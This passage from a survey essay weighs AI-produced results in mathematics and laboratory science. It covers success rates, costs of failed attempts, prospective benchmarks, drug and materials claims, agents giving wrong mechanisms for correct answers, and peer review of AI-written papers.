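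*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, is the wrong success rate. The 13 include problems that Aletheia "solved" by finding a solution in an existing paper, and the 700 were open only in the sense that the website listed them as open.

For a forecaster, the relevant count is the four apparently new solutions, which Liu also gives as the number Aletheia solved autonomously. Four out of 700 is 0.57%. Because there were so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16% to 1.5%. Tao's January estimate that AI tools could solve one or two percent of the open problems with little human help is at the upper end of this range or above it.

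The interval doesn't account for disagreement about what to count. Two of the four solutions settled only part of a problem, so the rate for complete solutions is 0.29%. The rate would have been 1.3% when Feng and colleagues still believed that nine solutions were new. The denominator matters much less here, since leaving out the 50 problems that Aletheia misread and the nine that turned out to have known answers raises the rate only from 0.57% to 0.62%.

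Nobody graded the 488 problems on which Aletheia's checker passed no answer, so the underlying model may have solved a few that the checker wrongly rejected. The study therefore measures the agent and its checker together.

In a similar study, the number of successes depends on whether we count statements or problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues gave a proof-searching agent all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. The agent resolved nine statements. But some of the 353 were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine came from seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously solved.

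### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. They included a construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of group whose existence had been a central open question, and solutions to three Erdős problems. Each result came with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the results "a selection" and does not disclose how many problems OpenAI tried. Willison (2026) remarked the same day, in *1st August 2026*, that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without reaching a solution.

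We therefore can't calculate a success rate from the ten results. They show that the model could solve problems that specialists had been stuck on for a long time, which a list of obscure Erdős problems would not show. But they could have come from a model that solves most such problems or from one that solves one in a hundred.

OpenAI's next announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, was less informative. It reported that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but not how many it had failed on. The advisory group, an independent body of mathematicians known as AGMAI, then asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks companies to publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts,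 a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When a company releases many results at once, AGMAI also asks how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models tried and failed to solve.

OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted a week later, when it released its 722 manuscripts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group counts as one success, the success rate is about 9%.

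It is better to count groups than manuscripts, because many manuscripts depend on one another. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026) explains that a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. It broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. If only the half verified at release were correct, and that half were spread evenly over the groups, the rate would be nearer 5%.

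Even 5% is several times Aletheia's rate ten months earlier, but the difference doesn't measure improvement because the problems were different. AGMAI asked for evidence of whether the failures were on problems as hard as the successes, and readers can't tell that from a total of 4,000. If 2,000 of the problems were famous ones that nobody expected the model to solve, its success rate on ordinary open problems is much higher than 9%. If most were obscure, its success rate on important problems is lower than 9%.

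### Tests that fix the problems in advance

A prospective test avoids these difficulties by fixing the problems and scoring rules before anyone runs the system. Four such tests cover research mathematics.

| Test | Who set it | How answers are checked | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Mathematicians, from their own unpublished research | Expert referees read each proof | Second round, 2026: 7 of 10 problems solved by at least one of four systems |
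| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI, a research organisation, with problems from working mathematicians | A program written for each problem | Some of the first 14 problems solved; the set has since grown to 50 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom | Lean | GPT-6 Astra 2 of 68; four other models 0 |
| HorizonMath | Wang and colleagues | Programs check constructions and compare formulas with known decimals | Most models under 10%; six new solutions in all |

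Choosing the problems in advance is not enough if the companies run the test themselves. First Proof began in February 2026 with ten lemmas (small theorems needed in a larger proof) from the research of eleven mathematicians. Experts judged about five of OpenAI's answers correct, and Aletheia had six accepted. But OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, and that the work was a "fast sprint", less clean than a controlled evaluation. OpenAI's score therefore measures how many problems its staff and model could solve together in that time, with an unstated number of tries.

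In the second round the organisers ran the four systems themselves. The systems' combined result was seven out of ten, so no single system can have done better and each may have done worse. With only ten problems, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the difference between five and six in the first round is not meaningful. Every First Proof problem has a short proof that a person has already found. This makes a failure easy to interpret, but the results are little evidence of how a system would do on unsolved problems.

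FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It leaves out general proofs because a program has to be able to check the answer. Its scores are also hard to interpret because the list of problems changes. Wang and colleagues note that Epoch AI had removed some problems after they were solved. If a model's score covers only the remaining problems, it leaves out the easiest ones and the successes on them, so it will look worse than a score on the original list.

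HorizonMath is also restricted to answers that a program can check. Wang and colleagues included some solved problems among its 113 to calibrate the test. A score of just under 10% can therefore include problems that people had already solved, so the count of new solutions is more useful. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol found three each, which is less than 3% of the list. Some of the unsolved problems may have no answer of the required kind, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

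FrontierMath Erdős is the strictest of the four. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet connection, but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers stored offline. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two conjectures, a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%.

A model with the same 3% chance of solving each problem would solve none about one time in eight, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the four models that solved nothing. Repeated runs are stronger evidence, because Astra solved its two problems, numbers 74 and 126, on every attempt, while each of the other models had failed on both.

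Requiring proofs in Lean excludes part of mathematics and makes failures harder to interpret. A model may find the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of the unit-distance proof, which took 18 pages of prose but 1.2 million lines in a later Lean version, mostly because it used a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. A model could therefore be better at mathematics than its score suggests. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a more famous open problem, which mathematicians would often accept as a final answer on the conjecture.

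None of the four tests requires a system to find a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it.

### What a success costs

Published costs range from less than $3 for each of Sander's packing records to the millions of dollars that, according to TechSpot, OpenAI spent on computing for its Navier–Stokes result. These figures are hard to compare unless they include the cost of failed attempts, as Adamczewski and Bloom's do.

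A budget of $300 for each of 68 conjectures comes to about $20,000, so the two successes cost roughly $10,000 each, counting the failures. The successful runs cost $218 and $247. The researchers then kept going, less systematically, with larger budgets and different settings. Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each successful attempt |
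|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheapest successful attempts on five open Erdős problems, counting one per problem, cost less than $1,600 in total. All the attempts, including failures, cost more than $220,000, about 140 times as much, or $44,000 per conjecture resolved. Much of that money went on 172 attempts at 56 conjectures, each of which Astra tried two to five times without solving it.

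The gap is a reason to be cautious about the cost OpenAI gave for its ten results. OpenAI said the tokens "needed to find solutions" cost roughly $2,000, which seems to leave out attempts on problems it did not solve. Willison read the figure as the cost of each problem, but OpenAI's page gives it as the total for all ten. OpenAI also used the prices of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the same tokens cost about twice as much at Astra's prices, which would bring the total to about $4,000.

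They learned this by making the same substitution themselves. Astra's prices were not yet public, so their software charged its use at Sol's prices, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 reached between $545 and $572. One of those attempts disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". They left the disproof out of the official score because it had cost $405. With a slightly larger budget, the score would have been three out of 68. Anyone comparing two models' scores should therefore check that both had the same budget.

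The October release has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Both figures leave out failed attempts. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the total comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. Failures may well use more, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise use up its whole budget, as all of Astra's unsuccessful attempts did in the main FrontierMath Erdős run.

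It is harder to put a price on the time people spend rejecting wrong answers. Mathematicians graded 212 of Aletheia's answers to find four that seem new, or 53 for each. At an hour per answer, that would be more than a week's work for every new result, not counting the time spent searching the literature. Most of the graders were not specialists in the problems, and their first pass was meant to reduce the number of answers quickly, even if that led to some misjudgements. It left 27 candidates for the team's experts.

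First Proof's second round had two or three referees per submission, so grading four systems on ten problems took between 78 and 117 reports. Feng and colleagues point out that people who argue that AI is speeding up mathematics usually count the hours saved on successes but not the hours spent on answers that turned out to be wrong, subtly broken or already known.

Lean does much of the grading, but people still have to work out what a proof means. When a company releases a large number of unverified manuscripts, it leaves this work to its readers. AGMAI therefore wants companies to do the literature search and produce a readable version of each proof before release, and to help pay for the work of understanding the results afterwards.

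### When one success is enough

When anyone can easily check an answer, we don't need to know how many attempts came before it to tell whether it is correct. The Hadamard matrix with 668 rows is a Hadamard matrix whether Claude found it on the first try or the millionth, and a theorem with a sound Lean proof is true however many attempts the proof took.

The objection is right for anyone who wants the result itself, and it is also right in computer security. Willison mentions that Anthropic had just spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems. People who rely on a system that Claude has broken need to replace it, however many other systems Claude failed to break.

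One success can also refute a claim that AI cannot do something, however many other problems AI fails on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats results such as the unit-distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

But the argument needs a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives confident answers to 10,000 problems, ten of them correct, and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. About ten wrong answers will pass, so about half of the accepted results will be false. If the model had tried only 20 problems and solved ten, the same checker would probably have accepted no wrong answers. A reader who sees the accepted results but not the number of attempts can't tell how many are likely to be false. Lean's kernel is reliable enough that this isn't a serious worry, but a hurried referee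 or a language model acting as judge is not.

An easy check of the proof also doesn't cover everything a discovery needs. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed the wrong question and eight or nine were to problems with known solutions. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification can't help with either problem. With thousands of attempts, the answers that pass the check will tend to include one for every misstated problem on the list, since those are the easiest to solve.

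To predict how well the system will do next, we need to know how many attempts it made as well as how many succeeded. A mathematician with one particular problem to solve needs to know the chance of success on similar problems, and someone budgeting for a research group also needs to know the cost of the failures. A fair comparison of two models uses the same problems and the same number of tries, because the weaker model can produce more discoveries if its owner spends more. The value of extra runs also depends on the problem. Astra resolved problem 74 every time and failed every time on most of the other conjectures, so more runs help with a few problems in between, such as 548 and 571, and may be a waste of money on the rest.

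## Judging discoveries in laboratory science

Laboratory science relies on measurements rather than a proof checker like Lean's kernel, and noise, impurities or a misread instrument can all produce a false success. Even a sound measurement shows only what happened under the conditions of that experiment. If a drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish, it may have blocked the intended protein, or it may be toxic to cells in general. Researchers separate these explanations with controls, such as healthy cells given the same dose, and with further experiments for which the explanations predict different results.

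An empirical claim often has two parts, a prediction that something will happen and a mechanism that explains why. The prediction can be right even if the mechanism is wrong. Someone who only wants to repeat the result under the same conditions doesn't need the correct mechanism, but people do need it to judge whether the result will also hold in another type of cell or in a patient.

### Google's AI co-scientist and leukaemia

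Google's Co-Scientist, described by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), generates hypotheses for researchers to test. A scientist states a goal in plain language, and agents that run on Google's Gemini models search the literature, write hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in simulated debates and rewrite the better ones. This process resembles evolutionary computation with a language model as the evaluator. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a method from chess that scores players by whom they beat.

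Over 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's output rose as the system spent more time computing. That is weak evidence of better science, because the ratings come from debates in which a language model picks the winner. Biomedical experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, was 2.36, close to the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

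The laboratory tests are better evidence. The researchers had Co-Scientist look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs, and sent 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, to oncologists. The oncologists chose five for laboratory testing, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, did so at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, while inhibiting a control line without leukaemia took a much higher concentration.

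However, an earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib alone did little for heavily pretreated patients with one genetic form of this leukaemia. Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug to untreated patients, a new hypothesis that needs its own trial. In a later analysis, Co-Scientist recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated patients, a group much like the one in the earlier trial.

The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The table gives the concentration that cut each cell line's growth by half.

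| Cell line | Kind of cell | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control without leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 inhibited KG-1a cells at a dose 18 times lower than the control cells needed. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed about five and ten times the control's dose, respectively, so the drug might harm other cells before it inhibited leukaemias like these. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a, but the evidence for this comes largely from one cell line, and the lines differ in many other ways.

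Success rates of three in five and one in three would also be easier to interpret alongside a comparison, such as the success rate of drugs that oncologists chose without the system. Gottweis and colleagues describe the experiments as a viability check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical testing.

Co-Scientist's ideas for treating liver fibrosis (scarring) did well at a similar stage. Experts selected three hypotheses, and drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval for treating a cancer. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, people had narrowed the search beforehand by asking specifically about epigenomic mechanisms, the chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence.

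### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Co-Scientist's best-known success was on a question that people had already answered. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which hijack phages to spread. One family of these islands makes its own heads but no tails, yet it is found in many species. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had found that this is because the heads leave the cell without tails, pick up loose tails from different phages, and can then enter whichever species each tail fits.

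In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, the two scientists explain how the test came about. Costa first asked Co-Scientist how conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA between bacteria, begins. It gave five hypotheses, and testing even the highest-ranked one would have taken many months. Penadés realized they could ask about the islands instead, because they already had the answer but had not published it. Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands widen their host range by interacting with tails from various phages.

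A literature search could not have found the unpublished experiments, but earlier papers could have revealed much of the answer. According to Arnold IT's *Google AI* (2025), the writer David Gerard objected that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that already contained a version of the hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues describe the input as "only minimal background information".

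Penadés's own account supports part of the objection. Specialists already knew that these islands need tails from elsewhere, that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, and that phages produce tails in excess. The question itself, how something without tails reaches many species, also points towards tails. The remaining step was to suppose that one kind of head can use tails from different phages. The team had taken years to reach it, partly because they had assumed that whatever left the cell was already a complete particle. The inference was good, but it combined known facts, several of which people had brought together in the question.

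Co-Scientist also did not produce the whole discovery. Penadés says it got the final picture right but did not explain the mechanism, in which heads and tails leave the cell separately and join outside. It did suggest examining two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which his team already knew to be decisive. Swapping them makes the head bind to different tails.

The Imperial teams published the biology and the AI test as companion papers in *Cell* in 2025, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. The mechanism is now well supported by the teams' experiments, while Co-Scientist contributed one good prediction in a test of the system.

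The system's untested ideas may be better evidence of what it can add. Penadés and colleagues report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that some of the five highest-ranked hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. One suggestion was that the islands also spread by conjugation, and Penadés said in the interview that his team had begun to test it. An October 2026 article on genomics, *Scientific slop*, still classes such examples as preliminary.

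### Robin and the retinal cells

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, takes part in more of the research cycle because it also analyses the experiments, though people do the bench work. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, interprets laboratory data and proposes follow-up tests.

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris. Robin proposed treating the disease by making these cells clear debris faster, and it selected drugs that might do so. One was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. In laboratory tests on human retinal cells, ripasudil had the predicted effect, as did a second drug, KL001. Robin explained KL001's effect as a change in the cells' daily rhythm,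 and FutureHouse (2025) reports that nobody, to its knowledge, had proposed that mechanism before.

Robin then suggested measuring which genes became more active after treatment with ripasudil. One was ABCA1, which Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists as a candidate mechanism. It is only a candidate because a drug changes the activity of many genes, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with its benefit. A direct test would be to switch off ABCA1 and see whether ripasudil still helps the cells clear debris.

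Critics on social media said the idea of treating dry macular degeneration with ripasudil was obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, no other group had proposed this class of drug for the disease, and that people would have struggled to arrive at the idea without its agents. Its team conceded in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the idea was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo.

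Whether the idea was obvious affects how much credit Robin deserves, but not whether the drug will work. To work, the drug must reach cells at the back of the eye, whereas glaucoma drugs mostly act at the front, and the faster clearing seen in a dish must also slow the disease in an eye. In May 2025 FutureHouse announced "the first discovery made by Robin". When the work appeared in *Nature* a year later, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) described "potential treatments" that still needed preclinical tests and clinical trials. The later wording fits the evidence, because the prediction has been confirmed only in cells and the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

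### Whether A-Lab made anything new

The dispute over A-Lab is about what its robots made. A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots run experiments and machine learning helps to plan and interpret them. In November 2023 Yan Zeng, Gerbrand Ceder and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 it attempted (71%).

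A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so a powder gives a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the pattern expected for the target. A match is not always conclusive, because two metals in a crystal can give very similar patterns whether they occupy separate, regular positions or mix at random across the same positions. If the target is the ordered version and chemists already know the disordered one, a match may mean that the lab has made a known material.

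A 2024 critique concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, according to Chemistry World. Ceder replied to the chemist Robert Palgrave, who had questioned the analysis, with further evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients, but this does not settle how the atoms are arranged. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder also conceded that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better, and said the aim had been to "demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

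In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left a success rate of 36 of 57, or 63%. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

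A-Lab made most of what it reported making, though that conclusion rests on the original team's re-analysis, which outside reviewers checked. The claim of discovery has not held up, since neither the re-analysis nor the new wording shows that any of the 36 compounds was new to chemistry, and the compound from the training data was not new even to the platform. Anyone who reads that an AI system has found a new material should ask which database or literature it is missing from, as with rediscovery in mathematics.

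### Agents that defended the wrong mechanism

The experiments on KIRA6 and ripasudil can't show whether the proposed explanations of how the drugs work are right. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, used a simulation in which the physics is known. The task was to find out whether the arrival times of light at a sensor in ice can distinguish muons from electrons.

Muons and electrons both give off light as they pass through the ice. A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its track that sends light toward the sensor produces a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. One sound way to tell them apart is to measure the share of the light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon. In one set of events ten metres from the sensor, that share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for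 electrons.

Eulig ran coding agents 28 times, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and four each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He flagged a run if the evidence the agent presented supported its answer, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or was broader than the data supported.

| What the prompt contained | Claude runs flagged | Gemini runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and practical details | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
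| The question and a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The sound measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background that included a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The three Claude agents flagged on the open question gave the same wrong explanation for their result. They measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. At ten metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separated the particles well. The agents said this was because the electron's compact shower gives a sharper early burst, but the muon's burst is sharper.

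Their measure worked for a different reason. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretched the duration and left most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the numbers of photons were similar, the share of light in the first quarter was 0.51 for both kinds of event. Someone who tested the measure only at ten metres would have accepted both the measure and the wrong explanation.

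The last prompt included the false claim that electrons have the larger share of early light. All five Claude agents rejected it because their data showed the opposite. One then chose a different measure and defended it by claiming that muon light spreads over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73. An agent that corrects someone else's mistake may still not check its own explanation.

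Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what will happen in a condition the agent did not use to justify it, and then testing that prediction. This exposed four of the seven flagged runs. He found the other three by recalculating their results with the sound measure, which requires already knowing what that measure is. He designed both checks after classifying the runs, so finding all seven can't be treated as a detection rate. An explanation can also pass the prediction test and still be wrong.

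The study is small, covers one simulation, relies on one person's classification and uses models older than the best ones of late 2026. It shows that the failure happens, but not how often. The same check can be used in real laboratories, though it costs more there. For example, if KIRA6 works best on stem-like leukaemia cells, it should also work on a stem-like line that wasn't used to form the hypothesis.

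### Levels of evidence

An empirical claim can reach five levels, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Level | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis proposed | A statement specific enough to fail, on record before the test | Co-Scientist's ideas about how conjugation begins |
| Prediction confirmed | A measurement with controls, under the conditions the claim names | Ripasudil in human retinal cells |
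| Mechanism supported | An experiment that changes the proposed cause, or one in which rival explanations predict something else | Swapping the proteins that join an island's head to a tail |
| Replicated elsewhere | An independent group repeats the experiment with its own materials | The A-Lab re-analysis would not count, because it reused the original patterns |
| Used in practice | People outside the project rely on the result, after any trials it requires | The Parkinson's monitor that won gold at the 2018 Humies |

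A claim can skip a level. Doctors may use a drug that has worked in trials before anyone knows how it works, and biologists may establish a mechanism that never has a practical use. It is therefore better to state the levels of the prediction and the mechanism separately, and to say who supplied the evidence. The protein-swapping experiments support a mechanism, but the Imperial teams did them, so Co-Scientist gets credit only for the hypothesis.

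*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that researchers publish each claim alongside a stronger one that they say the evidence does not support. For Robin, the supported claim might be that ripasudil helps human retinal cells clear debris in the laboratory, and the unsupported one that it treats macular degeneration. This would have helped A-Lab, whose paper could have stated from the start that its compounds might not be new to science. But the framework is conceptual, its only trial is a synthetic illustration, and someone must still decide how much a given experiment supports.

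*TruthInsightBench* (2026) tests the same idea prospectively on real agents. Its 40 tasks come from published studies in ten fields of science. Each agent receives data and a neutral goal, but not the study's conclusions, and must decide what the data support. A language model then scores the evidence for the agent's claims against 29 fixed items, so an agent can earn points for a null result or for a well-supported finding that the original researchers missed.

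Four coding agents running on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 35 of the 45 points for evidence that others can audit, and eight or nine of the ten for novelty. But they earned only about two of 15 for controls, one or two of 15 for checking that a result survives changes in the analysis, and almost none of the ten for showing that the result holds in other data. These steps would help rule out rival explanations. The researchers conclude that genuine discovery "remains out of reach", which is a broader claim than four agents on one model can support.

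The benchmark cannot test whether an agent would choose a good new experiment, because its data are fixed. The gene-transfer question was closer to laboratory research, but it was only one question, and Penadés chose it after Co-Scientist's ideas about conjugation had impressed Costa. A stronger test would record a system's ranked hypotheses on many questions before anyone does the experiments and report every outcome. Costa's five hypotheses about conjugation could be a small start if his laboratory publishes the results, whatever they are.

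## Judging whether the result matters to its field

A result can be correct, new and hard to get and still make no difference to the people who work on its subject, so a judge has to check its importance separately. For a few hours, Barreto and Price believed that GPT-5.2 had been the first to settle Erdős problem 333. But the problem, as Quanta Magazine points out, was not particularly important, and the excitement was about who had solved it. King lists picking important questions, not merely tractable ones, among the things people still do better than machines.

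A result matters to a field if it changes what people there know, do or try next. Referees and specialists can only predict such changes. The changes themselves, such as later use of the result and its practical consequences, can take years to appear.

### What peer review certifies

Since 2026 the Humies have accepted publication in a peer-reviewed journal as one way for a new result to qualify. Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, its system for writing machine learning papers, help show how much passing peer review proves.

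In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three manuscripts written by their AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. The team chose the three from a larger set after checking that the idea fitted the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was right, but did not edit them.

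One of the three manuscripts, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned before the review began. The other two scored below the threshold. The team's own researchers thought that one of the three was good enough for the workshop but none was good enough for the main conference.

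The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three average papers would have earned about two acceptances, so the system did slightly worse than a typical entrant, though three papers are too few to say much more. Sakana AI's announcement reports that the paper beat the threshold and outscored 55% of the human-written papers, but it omits the 70% acceptance rate, which Lu and colleagues include in their abstract.

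Reviewers also disagree a good deal about papers written by people. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, two groups of reviewers judged the same submissions. According to figures cited by Lu and colleagues, one group rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted, and accepted 17% of those the other rejected. If someone sends a rejected paper to five similar venues in turn, with an independent 17% chance at each, the chance that at least one accepts it is 61%. An AI system can write hundreds of papers cheaply, so a judge who hears of one acceptance needs to know how many submissions came before it. Lu and colleagues handled this well, because they used only one venue and reported all three outcomes.

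They also built an automated reviewer and use its scores as evidence that the system's papers improve with newer language models. Among 2025 conference submissions, which were too recent to be in its training data, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. It is much more lenient than the human reviewers at NeurIPS, so its approval means less than theirs.

*Nature* received the article about this work in July 2025 and accepted it in February 2026. Its referees judged the work of human researchers, who described their system, its failed submissions and the consent they had obtained. They did not certify that the AI-written manuscript contributed anything to machine learning. The best manuscript in the article had passed only a workshop's review, so the article does not prove that AI now writes papers of journal quality, though it could easily be cited that way.

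Journal publication is therefore useful evidence that a few referees, usually with no stake in the result, found it sound and worth printing. But they may have had no strong view of its importance, so publication doesn't prove that the result matters. A judge can also infer little from the lack of a journal article when a result is recent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was plainly important even though it had no conventional paper when Lean's checkers accepted it.

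### What specialists said about Erdős problem 1196

Problem 1196, which Liam Price gave to GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, drew more interest from specialists than the earlier Erdős problems that AI had solved. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in such a set is larger than x, the sum of 1/(n log n) over all numbers n in the set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best previous limit on the sum, about 1.399.

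In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues explain the method that grew out of the model's proof. The method uses a random sequence of whole numbers in which each divides the next. The sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set, because no member of such a set divides another. The probabilities that it contains each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the sequence contains each large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n), the conjecture follows.

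The hard part is finding a sequence with the right probabilities. Read backwards, each number in the sequence is the previous one divided by some factor. Work on primitive sets since Erdős's 1935 paper had implicitly used the rule "divide by the largest prime factor". That rule makes some numbers too likely and, used directly, gives a limit of about 1.78. The new rule picks the factor at random, choosing each power of a prime p that divides n with probability log p / log n. From 12, the sequence goes to 4 with probability 0.44 (dividing by 3), and to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each (dividing by 2 or 4).

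In the discussion on Bloom's page for *Erdős Problem #1196*, specialists gave a different and more useful account of the model's success than the press, which credited it to avoiding the probabilistic language that everyone else had used. Tao explained that earlier arguments had mostly tracked a number's size and largest prime factor, while the new ones use all its prime factors. Lichtman had long hoped to extend the old method to the several largest primes, but this led to a complicated optimisation problem. He compared the new proof to cutting the Gordian knot.

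Judges should consider what each expert stood to gain. According to Physics World, Lichtman called the proof a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a perfectly elegant argument. He knows the problem as well as anyone, and the proof beat his own record, but he also became a co-author of the paper that developed it. Daniel Litt, a critic of the hype about AI in mathematics, told Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the preceding months. Mild praise from a sceptic is probably better evidence than strong praise from someone with a share in the result.

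Tao's first reaction was conditional. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes him saying that a link between Markov processes, which are random step-by-step processes, and the prime factors of whole numbers "would be a meaningful contribution" well beyond this one problem. He later told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that people seemed to have had a mental block.

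Repeated runs supported the second remark. After Tao suggested in the forum that someone run the model on the problem again, Arb Research shared ten new runs in which GPT-5.4 Pro had instructions not to search the internet. Eight produced claimed proofs, after 38 to 67 minutes each, and almost all used a random sequence of divisors. These results make the problem look easier, but they also suggest that the method is natural and has several workable versions, which makes it more likely to be useful elsewhere.

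### Whether anyone uses the result

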